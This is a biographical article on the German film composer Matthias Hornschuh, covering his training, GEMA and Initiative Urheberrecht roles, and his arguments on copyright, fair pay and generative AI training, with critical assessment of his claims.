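# Matthias Hornschuh: film composer and spokesperson for creators on copyright and AI

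## Who is Matthias Hornschuh, and what has he done as a composer?

Matthias Hornschuh (born 1968) is a German composer for film, radio drama and theatre who lives and works in Cologne. He also trained as a musicologist and is a university lecturer. Since June 2021 he has been spokesperson for the creators in the Initiative Urheberrecht (IU, Authors' Rights Initiative), an alliance of more than 40 German associations and unions that represents about 140,000 authors and performers. He chairs mediamusic, the professional association of composers for film, television and other media, and in 2018 he joined the supervisory board of GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers. Since 2023 he has spoken publicly on copyright and generative AI, systems trained on large collections of existing material to produce text, images, music or speech.

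### Training

The fullest account of his education is Universität Wien's *Drei Fragen an* ("Three Questions for"), a profile that followed a panel talk on 19 June 2019 in a series on careers for musicologists. Hornschuh started on the violin. While still at school, he held a place for gifted pupils at the music academy in Detmold. He gave it up shortly after his school-leaving exam because he did not want to make music "nach Dienstplan", to a duty roster of the kind orchestras use. The profile has no dates for these events, but he was born in 1968 and would normally have taken the exam in the late 1980s.

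He then worked briefly as a professional rock and metal guitarist. When he stopped, he knew he would keep making music, but he also wanted to finish a degree, so he enrolled at the University of Cologne to study musicology, phonetics and linguistics. By his own account, he knew nothing about musicology and, having learned and played music all his life, wondered what anyone there could still tell him about it. He told his Vienna audience that this had been a serious misjudgement.

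Music psychology, the study of how people perceive and respond to music, changed his mind. As a violin student he had learned to listen as an audience would, and at university he became conscious of what he was doing and found words for it. He wrote his thesis for the Magister, an old German degree equivalent to a master's, on the functions and effects of music in film. In 2019 he still considered much of what he learned from it useful in his profession. Borrowing an idea from the musicologist Helmut Rösing, he called his own compositions applied music psychology.

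When asked to whom he would give a "Nobel Prize for music", Hornschuh chose Klaus-Ernst Behne, a professor of music psychology in Hanover, rather than a composer. He recommended Behne's 1994 volume of essays. He conceded that the book was hardly prize material, but he had found it touching how openly Behne showed himself in it, and he thought such openness deserved more attention.

### Scores, teaching and writing

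Matthias Hornschuh worked mainly as a composer for film, radio plays and theatre in 2019, according to Universität Wien. *Speakers*, the 2023 speaker list of SoundTrack_Cologne, a Cologne festival and congress for music in media, lists him as a film and radio-play composer. He also founded a business, Hornschuh Musik, which appears beside his name in *Matthias Hornschuh*, a 2025 speaker biography from mcbw, Munich's annual design and creative-industry week.

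Public records list few of Hornschuh's individual scores. VIAF, an international file that merges the name records of national libraries, lists one title in its entry *Matthias Hornschuh*: *Verhandlungssache* ("A Matter for Negotiation"), a crime radio play set around the state criminal police of North Rhine-Westphalia. The entry does not give the year, the broadcaster or his role in the production, though he presumably wrote the music. The short listing is not evidence that he has written little, because libraries catalogue books and published recordings, and music written for a television film or a single broadcast seldom becomes either.

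Hornschuh teaches film music and the music business at various European universities, according to *Matthias Hornschuh*, a speaker biography from the Cologne pop festival and convention c/o pop. The biography also calls him a systematic musicologist, a scholar in the branch of musicology that deals more with perception, acoustics and the psychology of music than with music history. Neither c/o pop nor mcbw, which mentions universities in Germany and abroad, names the institutions.

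More information is available about his writing on film music. *Der Soundtrack unserer Träume* ("The Soundtrack of Our Dreams"; Heiland and Piegler, 2013) brought together psychoanalysts, musicologists and working composers. In the preface, Konrad Heiland, a psychotherapist and music therapist in Cologne, complained that books on psychoanalysis and cinema had examined plots and characters but neglected the music. He also criticized current film and television for constant background music that leaves no room for silence, and for prefabricated electronic set pieces used by formula.

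Hornschuh's contribution is a study, about twenty pages long, of Christopher Nolan's Batman film *The Dark Knight* (2008). Its main title, "Why So Serious?", is one of the Joker's lines and also the name of a track on the soundtrack album by Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The subtitle gives the thesis that film music is a "Miterzähler", or co-narrator. A co-narrating score conveys something that image and dialogue leave out, rather than doubling what the picture already shows, as fast strings do in a chase. For instance, Zimmer's music for the Joker is built largely on one straining string tone, which can make a shot feel threatening before anything threatening has happened.

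According to Theo Piegler's preface to Heiland and Piegler, Hornschuh argues that the film dismantles a familiar order, and with it a mental defence that psychoanalysts call splitting, which sorts the world into wholly good and wholly bad. Anxiety and disorientation follow when this defence fails, and Hornschuh draws a parallel to unpredictable terrorism and rampage killings in present-day societies. Like his thesis, the argument concerns how music affects the viewer.

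He has also written an essay on Krzysztof Komeda (1931–1969), the Polish jazz pianist who composed the music for Roman Polanski's *Knife in the Water* and *Rosemary's Baby*. VIAF lists it under its Polish title, which means "A Detached Melancholic: Komeda and His Film Music". It appeared in a book on the search for a Polish New Wave in cinema.

### How a media composer earns a living

*Urheberrecht* is usually translated as "copyright", but the literal translation, "authors' right", is closer to how the German law works. Under the German act of 1965, the author of a work is the human being who created it, so a company cannot be an author. Authors cannot sell or give away the right itself during their lifetime. It passes to their heirs when they die and ends 70 years later. A producer buys a composer's permission to use the music, and the contract settles whether that permission is exclusive,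 how long it lasts and which uses it covers.

The act protects authors' personal and economic interests. Authors decide whether and how to publish a work, can insist on a credit, and can object to distortion of it. In film they can object only to gross distortion, which makes it harder for one contributor to block a whole production. Authors are also entitled to fair pay. If a contract pays less than that, the author can demand a change to it. The act also lets authors' associations negotiate common pay standards with the companies that use their members' work. Musicians and actors hold a separate, related right in their performances.

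Under American law, by contrast, a commissioned film score can be a "work made for hire" if both sides sign an agreement saying so. The law then treats the studio as the author, and the composer never owns the copyright. Under British law, a freelance composer is the first owner but can sign over the whole copyright and waive the personal rights too. In practice, the systems differ less than these rules suggest. A German composer with little bargaining power may grant a producer very wide rights for a single fee, while American film composers commonly keep, by contract, a share of the royalties from broadcasts. The principle still matters in disputes about who may license a work, because in Germany the rights always originate with a person.

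Composers are typically paid for a score in two stages. First, the production company or broadcaster pays a fee to commission the music. This fee often has to cover studio time and musicians as well as the composing. In return, the composer delivers the score and allows the producer to combine it with the pictures.

The second stage runs through a collecting society, a body that licenses many authors' works together, collects the fees and pays them out to its members. Composers who join GEMA entrust it with licensing uses such as broadcasting and public performance, because a television station could not negotiate with every composer whose music it plays in a week, nor could a composer track every broadcast. Users of the music pay GEMA, and they or the producers report which music a programme contained and for how long. GEMA then deducts its costs and divides the money under a distribution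 plan. Composers receive a further payment when a film is repeated on television, but not while it stays in the archive.

Hornschuh described his position to Universität Wien in much the same terms. He always works under individual contracts for a specific piece of work, and he lives on licence and usage fees. If nobody uses the music, he isn't paid, which he called "mein Risiko" (my risk). He told the students that the stress is very high and that more than once he had not known how he would pay his bills. He said anyone afraid of insecurity, of being alone and of empty bank accounts should think again about going freelance.

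He therefore advised students who choose the freelance life to find out about professional associations. They need not join at once, he said, but should at least seek contact with a network that can advise and protect them, or support them when things go wrong. He had helped build such networks himself, and said that money had never been his main interest. He also told the students to learn to speak into a microphone. He argued that people who cannot present themselves waste what they have to say, and that most universities do not teach this skill, which freelancers need to survive.

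His last piece of advice, to stay critical, was political. The EU had just passed its 2019 copyright directive, which made large platforms answerable for protected works that their users upload. A less noticed part of the directive, on automated analysis of texts and other data, later became central to the dispute over AI training. Hornschuh accused Facebook and Google of campaigning against the directive with words chosen to frighten, such as "upload filter" and "censorship". He pointed out that the directive regulated these same platforms, and that their algorithms, which nobody outside could inspect, influenced which opinions reached an audience. He thought these were too often hateful opinions, because anger brings clicks.

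He was right about the companies' interest in the outcome, but his account of the opposition is incomplete. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated in German cities in March 2019, and legal scholars and civil-liberties groups had their own reasons to worry about filters. A platform can hardly keep unlicensed works out of millions of uploads without software, and software is poor at recognising parody or lawful quotation.

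## How did a composer become spokesperson for Germany's authors and performers?

Hornschuh already held two offices in the music business when he advised the Vienna students in June 2019. That February, after negotiations over the EU copyright directive had stalled, Hornschuh (2019) commented on the dispute in the music newspaper nmz under the ironic title *Neues vom Urheberrechtsextremisten* ("News from the Copyright Extremist"). The newspaper introduced him as chair of mediamusic and a member of GEMA's supervisory board.

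### Offices in music and cultural policy

Mediamusic is one of several associations for a small profession. Film composers can also join the Deutsche Filmkomponistenunion, and both belong to the IU. Hornschuh was chair of mediamusic by February 2019 and may have taken over well before then. He still held the post in 2025, according to mcbw.

By November 2021 he held four more posts, all in his home state of North Rhine-Westphalia (NRW), according to a short biography in *IU Mag #1* (2021), the first issue of Initiative Urheberrecht's digital magazine. He was deputy president of the Landesmusikrat NRW, the umbrella organisation of the state's music associations, and a board member of the Kulturrat NRW, which represents cultural associations from all the arts in state politics. He sat on the advisory board of CREATIVE.NRW, a state-backed centre that promotes the creative industries. He was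 also a deputy member of the state media commission, which oversees private radio and television.

None of his biographies gives a start date for these four posts, and it is unclear whether he still holds them all. The Initiative Urheberrecht website still lists them, but its list matches the one from November 2021 and may be out of date. Reinhard Knoll, interviewed in *Ein kleiner Motor kann viel Bewegung erzeugen* (Roth, Stumpf and v. Zahn, 2023), stepped down as president of the Landesmusikrat on 19 August 2023 after almost eight years. An undated biography from c/o pop places Hornschuh on the council's executive committee but does not call him deputy president.

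### GEMA's supervisory board

The composers among GEMA's members elected Hornschuh to its board at the general assembly of May 2018, and he took up the seat on 17 May (GEMA, 2018). It was apparently his first term, since he was not among the winners of the previous election reported in GEMA's *virtuos 02-2015* (2015). He was still on the board in November 2022, during the following term. In May 2024 the composers elected him for another three years (GEMA, 2024), and GEMA's *Struktur und Organisation* (2026) lists him as a member on 1 January 2026.

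The board has 15 members: six composers, four lyricists and five publishers. Each profession elects its own representatives. GEMA's *Geschäftsordnung für den Aufsichtsrat* (2017) requires the chair to come from the composers and the two deputy chairs to come from the lyricists and the publishers.

Only ordinary members of GEMA can stand for these seats. Ordinary membership requires several years in the society and a minimum income from it. At the end of 2018, 4,161 of GEMA's 73,914 members, fewer than 6 percent, had this status, according to its *Geschäftsbericht 2018*. The others send a few dozen delegates to the general assembly. Board members are therefore elected more by established professionals than by the membership as a whole.

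The supervisory board oversees the full-time executives and approves the annual accounts. It met on eleven days in 2018. That year GEMA took in about 1.02 billion euros, of which it could distribute 860 million. Committees do much of the detailed work. Hornschuh now sits on those for finance, the statutes, communication and culture, and is a substitute on those for licence fees and for the distribution plan.

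He joined the board when online platforms were already its main political concern. The 2018 assembly had to decide how to divide income from YouTube and similar services, including back payments for 2009 to 2016. At the same meeting, Harald Heker, then chief executive, urged members to sign a petition for the EU directive.

By 2024 AI was GEMA's most pressing political topic. Ralf Weigand, the chair of its supervisory board, told the federal justice minister that if companies used members' music as raw material for profit, someone had to pay for it. GEMA offers licences to AI companies and has taken some of them to court. When Hornschuh calls for payment for AI training, he speaks as an elected representative of people who would receive the money, including himself as a composer. He is open about this, and his biographies usually name his GEMA seat. He knows first-hand how composers earn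 a living, but he is a party to the dispute over what the law already requires, as are the AI companies.

### How the Initiative Urheberrecht works

Individual artists belong to the IU only through their own association or union. The IU had 44 member organisations in December 2024, according to its entry in the parliamentary lobby register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Förderverein Initiative Urheberrecht e.V* (2026). These organisations represent writers, journalists, translators, photographers, illustrators, directors, actors, dancers, game developers, composers and orchestral musicians, among others.

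Publishers hold a third of the seats on GEMA's supervisory board, but the IU speaks only for authors and performers. Publishers share these creators' interest in strong copyright, but the two sides can disagree over how to divide the income. In November 2016, a Berlin court ruled against the way GEMA gave publishers a share, and GEMA had to recalculate payments going back to 2012. It finished in Hornschuh's first year on the board.

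The IU is a registered association in Bonn with an office in Berlin. Its members elect a board every three years. The current chair is Micki Meuser, a film composer who has sat on GEMA's supervisory board since 2015, so both he and Hornschuh, the IU's best-known speaker, help to oversee GEMA. Katharina Uppenbrink, who came from an association of screenwriters, has been managing director since 2014. She is the only person listed in the lobby register as lobbying directly for the IU. Hornschuh is not listed, which fits a public role, because the register covers contact with parliament and the government but not interviews and articles.

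The IU has little money for an alliance that claims to represent 140,000 people. In 2025 it received between 40,001 and 50,000 euros in membership fees, or roughly 1,000 euros per member organisation. It spent between 20,001 and 30,000 euros on lobbying, with staff time equal to a quarter of one full-time job. These figures exclude office-holders' unpaid work and the member organisations' spending on their own campaigns.

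The IU also depends on project grants. Since 2020, federal cultural funds distributed by Initiative Musik, a public funding company, have supported some of the IU's work, especially communications, and helped pay for the 2021 magazine. The federal government has therefore partly funded an organisation that lobbies it, which is common in German cultural life. For 2025, the IU declared public grants as its second source of income after membership fees, but no grant above 10,000 euros.

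### The change of June 2021

Before Hornschuh, the IU's spokesperson was Gerhard Pfennig, a lawyer who had earlier run VG Bild-Kunst, the collecting society for visual artists. On 1 June 2021 the member organisations met online and thanked him as he withdrew from active work. The Bundestag had passed the law implementing the EU directive twelve days earlier. Initiative Urheberrecht's press release that day, *Abschied und Neustrukturierung* (2021) ("Farewell and Restructuring"), called the law a milestone and especially praised the change in platforms' liability. Pim G. Richter, a screenwriter who then chaired the board, credited Pfennig with contributing to a series of reforms, from the law on authors' contracts to the directive.

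The release also said that, after the long effort over the directive, the IU wanted to give creators more prominence, especially in the alliance's public image. Legal expertise would remain necessary, and the board and Uppenbrink planned to divide the tasks differently and announce the details in the autumn. Hornschuh would help shape the new structure as "Sprecher der Kreativen" (spokesperson for the creators).

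Pfennig had been spokesperson of the IU. Hornschuh is spokesperson for authors and performers, while Uppenbrink runs the organisation. The release mentions no vote, and the IU's later biographies say that it "appointed" him. His democratic mandate comes from the composers who elected him at GEMA, and the IU's member organisations give him the authority to speak for novelists or photographers.

The IU did not say publicly why it chose Hornschuh, but there are several likely reasons. He chaired one of its member associations, had spent three years on GEMA's board during the fight over the directive, and was used to writing and lecturing. As a composer who lives on licence fees, he could also speak about them from experience, which a lawyer could not. Opponents of the directive had often presented it as a gift to large media companies, and having a freelancer as spokesperson helped to counter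 that claim.

The IU chose Hornschuh as its spokesperson for a dispute with technology companies, and the press release is about platforms, fair pay and the implementation of the directive. Generative AI played no part in the appointment, which came a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The IU later used him in a second dispute with technology companies, over generative AI, and by March 2026 five of the seven projects in its lobby entry explicitly concerned that technology.

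### Fair pay before the AI debate

The IU held its ninth copyright conference on 22 November 2021, when Germany was waiting for a new government after the federal election and many artists had lost most of their work because of the pandemic. The next day Hornschuh summed up the discussion for the IU's members in *9. Urheberrechtskonferenz der IU*. He wrote that most of the artists' contributions shared the view that social protection is impossible without adequate pay. A pension or health insurance scheme for freelancers is of limited use if they earn too little to pay into it.

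He also reported the view of Georg Nolte, a lawyer for Google Germany, that the EU had concentrated on the rights of rightholders when it made the directive, while Germany had concentrated on the rights of users when it implemented it. Other sessions covered the EU's planned rules for large platforms and a dispute between the book trade and libraries over lending e-books.

Hornschuh saw the separate complaints as parts of one ecosystem, with food chains, dependencies and imbalances. He therefore proposed treating fair pay as a question of sustainability. He called himself a great friend of free-range, organic, fair-trade authors, and asked why people should deny authors and performers what they consider right for chickens and rainforests.

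The joke's argument is that the low price of eggs or a music subscription can hide a burden on someone else, and that a system that pays its producers too little will eventually lose them. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an overused forest shrinks, while the amount of new music on streaming services was growing every year. Hornschuh needs the narrower claim that fewer people can make music as a profession and that something valuable is lost with them. That claim is plausible, but a comparison with ecology can't establish it.

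His longer comment in the IU's magazine the same month begins with Stefan Schwietert's documentary about Bill Drummond, formerly of the pop group The KLF. Drummond imagines waking up to find that all music has disappeared, and he thinks music lost its meaning once it was always available. Hornschuh connects this with Walter Benjamin, the German critic who argued in the 1930s that a work of art loses its "aura" when technology can copy it.

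During the lockdowns, Hornschuh continued, music survived wherever it could be digitised. Streams and living-room concerts comforted people at home. But anything available everywhere is no longer special, and streaming services were selling music off cheaply by subscription. Concerts had grown for a decade because nobody can copy a live event. When the pandemic stopped them, it became obvious that the internet had no binding terms of trade for culture. Subscriptions soared, but most of the people who had made the music received nothing, even though they had work to offer and an audience for it.

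The argument combines the complaint that abundance makes music feel worthless with the complaint that platforms pay too little for it. Copyright reform can help with pay but not with abundance, because a properly licensed service offers just as much music as a badly licensed one.

Hornschuh also wrote that the money is mainly in licence and usage fees, and therefore in copyright. Figures elsewhere in the same magazine support this for the composers and lyricists he represents, but not for the performers. The figures come from an online survey about 2018 and 2019, part of a study that music-industry associations published. Composers and lyricists received 77 percent of their income from collecting societies. Singers and instrumentalists received 5 percent from collecting societies and 67 percent from live performances and studio work, so a better copyright law would have done little for those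 whose concerts had been cancelled.

Even so, he was proud of the reform. He praised the right to fair pay for authors throughout Europe, the duty of dominant platforms to obtain licences, the stronger position of collecting societies, and better protection against contracts that buy all rights for a single fee. He called the platform rule a paradigm shift. Tobias Holzmüller, then GEMA's chief lawyer and now its chief executive, was more cautious in an interview in the same issue. He said most platforms already had licence agreements for music, so he expected gradual improvement as these came up for renewal.

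AI appears in the magazine only briefly, in a statement by Matthias Röder of the Karajan Institute that it was changing musicians' business models. Hornschuh does not discuss AI in his comment. He also does not list section 44b of the German copyright act, which the same reform had added, among the gains. This text and data mining (TDM) exception allows automated analysis of lawfully accessible works without permission or payment, unless the rightholder has reserved the use.

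## What did he argue when generative AI arrived in 2023?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the IU had no position on generative AI, and its member organisations had still not agreed on one the following spring. Hornschuh therefore called his essay of 3 April 2023 for the Deutscher Kulturrat, the umbrella body of German cultural associations, a personal text. The essay, *Künstliche Intelligenz vs. künstlerische Intelligenz* (2023) ("Artificial versus Artistic Intelligence"), begins with the director Ari Folman asking the composer Max Richter for discreet documentary music for *Waltz with Bashir*, a film about Folman's lost memories of the Lebanon war. Richter replied that a film about trauma probably needed the big emotional music of a feature film.

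Hornschuh conceded that a machine might soon produce something similar, but argued that the decision to break the rule came from an artist who had absorbed the film. He expected the damage at the cheaper end of the market, in agency texts, stock photos, generic pop and music that only fills a silence. Losing that income would then hurt artists whose own work was still in demand. He was already calling for licences and payment for training data, verifiable information about its origin, and a share of the revenue for rightholders.

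### The campaign

Sixteen days later, the IU set out its position in an open letter, Initiative Urheberrecht's *Urheber:innen und Künstler:innen fordern Maßnahmen zum Schutz vor generativer KI* (2023), dated 19 April. In it, 43 associations and unions appealed to the EU institutions working on the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. The Commission had drafted the act in 2021 without generative AI in mind. The associations wanted rules above all for providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their applications. Before putting a model on the European market, a provider would have to disclose its training material and prove a legal basis for using it. The provider would also be liable for what the model produced.

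On 26 April the IU invited members of parliament to a Berlin cinema. Hornschuh opened the evening by warning that photographers would lose their profession if pictures no longer counted as a reflection of reality. A senior official from the justice ministry praised the open letter, according to Initiative Urheberrecht's *Artificial Intelligence Needs Guard Rails* (2023). The next day, negotiators in the European Parliament agreed on special duties for generative AI, and the full Parliament adopted its draft on 14 June. Anke Schierholz, head of the legal department at VG Bild-Kunst, attributed the late additions on copyright to the alarmed statements of artists and journalists. She was an ally of the campaign, but the timing makes it plausible that these statements had some influence.

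Two days after the vote, the IU demonstrated at the Brandenburg Gate under the slogan "AI? Act now!". The directors' association had told its members in Bundesverband Regie's *Mitgliederinformationen 17 23* (2023) to expect a one-hour event with T-shirts and whistles, where a photographer and a cameraman would record pictures for the press and for politicians in Berlin. The IU's own report, Initiative Urheberrecht's *Demo vor Brandenburger Tor* (2023), gives no attendance figure, though the pictures probably mattered more than the size of the crowd.

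Hornschuh gave his keynote at SoundTrack_Cologne on 20 June. The next day he spoke to the Bundestag's culture committee about music streaming. The committee had invited three other people to speak about generative AI (Bundestag, *Protokoll der 38. Sitzung*, 2023).

In September the IU published a position paper developed with lawyers and AI researchers. In the press release, Initiative Urheberrecht's *Aktuelles IU Positionspapier zu Generativer KI* (2023), Hornschuh said one could argue about whether AI justified fear, but it certainly justified anger. There was new cause for anger in November, when the German, French and Italian governments opposed a statutory transparency duty. George's *11. Internationale Urheberrechtskonferenz* (2023) described a creative sector in uproar at the IU's annual conference that month, where Hornschuh co-moderated the politicians' panel.

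### Unpaid training and competing output

Hornschuh set out his case at length twice in June, in the introduction to Initiative Urheberrecht's *IU Mag #7 Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) and in his keynote, *ai, authors rights & moral and personality rights* (2023). In the keynote he divided generative AI into input, processing and output. Input is the training material, which includes protected works and recordings as well as personal data such as medical records. Processing turns this material into a model. He called processing a black box because the operators admit they do not fully understand it. That is true in a limited sense, because operators know their data and training method but usually cannot explain why billions of learned numbers lead to a particular output.

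AI output is not a work under German law, because a work needs a human creator. Hornschuh was less certain about people who write prompts. In the magazine he wrote that someone who uses AI as an instrument will be the author, and in Cologne he said the status of prompts needed more discussion. By September the IU had decided that a prompt alone creates no rights, though people who use AI as a tool in their own creative work keep theirs. In his one-page chart *Urheberrecht & Generative Künstliche Intelligenz*, Hornschuh warned of potential fraud if members of collecting societies register generated pieces as their own.

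His main complaint was that companies trained AI on works without permission or payment, and that the resulting products competed with those works. He argued that creators were therefore training, unpaid, the machines that would take away their livelihood. He expected that large platforms would soon find it much cheaper to generate content than to license it.

At the April evening, the songwriter Diane Weigmann argued that thousands of generated tracks a day would spread the same money over a larger repertoire, because more songs do not bring more listeners. This holds only if people play the generated tracks, since streaming services generally divide income by plays.

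Sebastian Stober, a professor of artificial intelligence in Magdeburg, did not share the fear that AI would make artists obsolete. He told the same audience that a flood of AI art might raise the esteem for real art. Hornschuh included this objection when he summarized Stober's talk for the magazine. It is compatible with Hornschuh's April essay, because more admiration for great film scores would not support composers who live on background music.

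Hornschuh also argued that because a model cannot "unlearn" a work, each training run has a permanent effect, and payment must be correspondingly high and long-lasting. The premise needs qualifying. Initiative Urheberrecht's own position paper, *Generative KI* (2023), noted that Americans were discussing whether courts could order a company to delete an entire model. The company could then train a new one without the disputed works, at great expense.

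Permanence also does not determine a fair price. Listeners cannot unhear a film score either, and nobody calculates the composer's fee on that basis. Permanence is a better argument for asking permission first. A stronger argument for lasting payment is the paper's observation that companies generally keep the collected works after training, partly so they can train again.

### Five demands and a separation of businesses

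In Cologne Hornschuh summed up the demands of the authors' associations in five points:

- Providers disclose the origin, nature, extent and legality of their training data.
- All AI-generated output carries a label.
- Authors and performers receive payment for works and recordings used in training.
- Nobody trains AI on works or personal data without consent.
- AI has no human rights.

He admitted that the last point sounded silly. The magazine version shows that he meant the wording of laws. When the AI Act refers to freedom of expression or artistic freedom, these freedoms should belong only to people. The Commission's draft exempted some deepfakes from labelling to protect both freedoms. A person who makes a satirical deepfake can still invoke them, so the principle does not remove the exception. In September, the IU accepted that constitutional law might rule out a label in rare cases.

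Labelling divided the campaign more than the list suggests. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer who had played a key role in drafting the IU's statement, doubted that labels would do much. He showed the April audience an American campaign video that was labelled as made entirely with AI. He argued that many viewers would see the label as a seal of quality, since people are constantly told that AI is cleverer than they are. Hornschuh replied that society has a binding traffic code even though drivers can break it. He told his Cologne audience that labels would not solve every problem but would help those who wanted to know, though this did not address Höppner's concern about other viewers.

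Hornschuh also called for a strict separation between generating content and distributing it. He said companies that provide foundation models should not be allowed to run central platforms, especially search engines and social media. The proposal came from the IU's April letter. To justify it, he asked how society could agree on what is true if the companies that generate content also own the channels through which people find it, and he named Google as an example.

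The separation would also protect creators commercially. A platform that owns a generator has an incentive to recommend its own output, because it pays no royalties on it, and labelling that output would not remove the incentive. But the separation would have required breaking up Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the AI Act mainly regulates product safety. The final act of 2024 contains no such rule. The IU had also asked for a ban on favouring AI-generated content over human work, which addresses the same conflict of interest with far less disruption.

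### The cloned voice

Hornschuh's objections went beyond payment. In Cologne he quoted the slogan of a voice-cloning service, which promised to clone anyone's voice in seconds. He then asked his audience to imagine Emma Watson's voice reading Hitler's *Mein Kampf* while the actress could do nothing about it. Anonymous users had circulated such a recording in January 2023. Hornschuh called the separation of a voice from its person monstrous.

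Hornschuh starts with the example of an actress who earns her living with her voice. German law gives her rights in her performances, and it also protects her relationship to her personal data, as it does for any person. He considers the two protections almost identical because each concerns something immaterial that cannot be separated from a person, whether a work, a performance or personal information, and each expresses human dignity. He pointed out that the German copyright act does not mention remuneration until the second sentence of section 11.

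That reading of the act is a little selective. The first sentence of section 11 protects authors in their personal relationship to the work, but also in its use, which is where the money comes from. The two protections also differ in practice. A clone that speaks new words need not copy any of the actress's performances, so her performer's right may not help her. She would rely on the general right of personality, under which a Hamburg court in 1989 stopped an advertiser from imitating the voice of the late comedian Heinz Erhardt. A composer whose melody is one of millions in a training set has suffered a much less personal harm.

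The parallel is more persuasive when he applies it to responsibility. He argued that authors answer for their works, as when a photographer vouches that a historic picture is authentic or an investigative journalist stakes their reputation on an accusation. When an AI system imitates their style, nobody takes that responsibility. Höppner similarly objected in the Initiative Urheberrecht magazine that AI companies could use authors' works to produce fakes and manipulate people.

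If the harm is personal, money cannot fully make up for it, and creators must be able to refuse. This explains why Hornschuh demanded consent as well as payment. It also creates a difficulty for the IU, which said in September that it preferred prior consent but also considered a statutory licence. Under this licence, companies could use works without asking, as long as they paid and the author had not objected. It would bring in money from many users with little paperwork, but authors who had never heard of it would be paid without having been asked.

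### The mining exception and Maamar's reading

A computer has to copy a text before it can analyse it, and copying normally requires permission. The 2019 directive therefore contains two exceptions for text and data mining, as Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) explains. Article 3 covers research organisations and heritage institutions. Article 4, the basis of section 44b in the German act, covers everyone but lets rightholders opt out. For works published online, the opt-out must be machine-readable.

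Hornschuh called this rule misguided. He said lawmakers had assumed that mining served the common good and could do little harm. That assumption is reasonable for a program that searches thousands of medical papers for a drug's side effects, because its findings do not replace the papers. But a generative model can produce substitutes for the works it was trained on. He wanted permission, payment and penalties instead. He also wrote that the rule had passed against bitter resistance from European authors' associations, though his own comment on the reform in 2021 had left it out.

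Niklas Maamar, a lawyer at the firm Noerr, gave members of parliament a less welcome account of the law at the April evening, and the IU printed it in the same magazine. He read section 44b as allowing companies to train AI on protected works, even commercially, unless the rightholder has expressly objected. This reverses the usual rule in copyright, since the author has to act to prevent the use instead of the user having to ask first.

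Maamar nevertheless agreed with Hornschuh that the opt-out did not work. The law required a machine-readable objection, but there was no technical standard for making one, so the right that was supposed to justify the exception was largely unusable. He proposed extending robots.txt, a file that websites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which parts they may read. The extended file could state for each work whether training was forbidden, free or allowed for a fee, and collecting societies could distribute the fees. Hornschuh, too, wanted a common data format and payment.

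Maamar's system would let a company use a work until someone objects, while Hornschuh's would make it wait until someone agrees. Most creators will probably never fill in a form to do either, so the default decides what happens to most works. Both proposals are also limited because, as Maamar mentioned, EU copyright law does not reach training in the United States, where companies had built most of the leading models. The IU's proposal in its April letter addressed this better than a reform of section 44b would, because it required companies to prove a legal basis before selling a model in Europe, wherever the training took place.

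By September the Initiative Urheberrecht (IU) was arguing that the exception in Section 44b probably did not cover generative AI at all. Its paper argues that the section is about extracting information such as patterns and trends, whereas training stores patterns in a form no human can read or use. The paper compares this to the difference between a recipe and a dish. It also reports a remark by Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who had steered the directive, that nobody had thought of AI when writing the exception.

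The IU acknowledged that others read the law differently, and neither of its arguments is decisive. Section 44b does not require that a human read the patterns, and a generally worded rule can cover a technology its drafters did not foresee. Besides, automated text generation had come up during the negotiations. A stronger point is that section 44b requires companies to delete their copies once they are no longer needed for mining, while the IU's experts reported that companies usually kept them. German courts only began to rule on the dispute in 2024.

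The two positions are also in some tension. In June, Hornschuh blamed the exception for enabling the mass taking of works, but in September he said it presumably did not apply. A lawyer can argue both, one in case the other fails, but they lead to different political requests. If the exception does not cover training, the remedy is to enforce copyright law rather than amend the exception.

### His facts

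In the Initiative Urheberrecht magazine, Hornschuh said that 100 percent of all digitally available works and recordings had probably been used for training. He cited no evidence, and outsiders could not have obtained any while companies kept their data secret. Evidence available by 2023 suggests the figure was too high. OpenAI had filtered 45 terabytes of web text down to about 570 gigabytes for GPT-3, and Meta had just released a music generator that it said was trained on 20,000 hours of licensed music.

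A weaker version of the claim is well supported. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports that language models are typically trained on enormous quantities of unlicensed text, and presents eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text as an alternative. Hornschuh's argument about consent and payment depended only on this weaker claim.

He was also wrong to say that none of the important foundation models came from a company or group based in the EU. An international research project trained BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, on a French public supercomputer. In his April essay, he had claimed that GPT-4 was 5,000 times as capable as its predecessor, but there is no recognised way to measure this.

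In Cologne he cited a new Stanford study as proof that only two of ten relevant foundation models took account of copyright clauses in terms of use when collecting training data. In the study, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, published five days earlier, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) graded ten providers against twelve requirements from the Parliament's draft, with up to four points for each. The requirement on copyrighted data measured disclosure. Under the *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance*, a provider that did not describe such data got zero, and one that separated copyrighted from other material in detail got four. The score did not depend on whether the provider had permission to use the works, so a company that had licensed everything but disclosed nothing would get zero.

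The two models he had in mind were probably BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, which came from the research group EleutherAI. According to Greenberg's *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?*, BLOOM's only zero was for information about EU member states, so it must have received some points for copyright. EleutherAI received 19 of 20 points for data and computing resources, so it must have received at least three of the four for openness about copyright, one of the best scores. Yet it had trained GPT-NeoX in just the way Hornschuh objected to, on a public collection that included nearly 200,000 books from a pirate library.

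The study supports his first demand. Bommasani and colleagues found that providers did worst on disclosing copyrighted training data, and they thought better disclosure was feasible. Techzine's *Research* reported that Luminous, the language model of the German company Aleph Alpha, received no points for copyright and five of 48 overall. Hornschuh had singled out Aleph Alpha in his keynote, and his criticism was fair on transparency.

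## How has he pressed the case in Brussels, Berlin and public debate since 2024?

Hornschuh's later arguments build on his April 2023 essay on artificial and artistic intelligence. In it, he tells the story of Max Richter, who had no experience of film music when he took on *Waltz with Bashir* and won a European Film Award for the score. Hornschuh concluded that AI could not replace what is original in human art as long as it could not turn its own experience into artistic practice.

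The story is good evidence of what a composer adds to a film, but weaker evidence that producers will keep paying composers for it, because Richter's decisive contribution was an idea about what kind of music the film needed. Copyright does not protect ideas, and a director who has the same idea can now describe it to a music generator.

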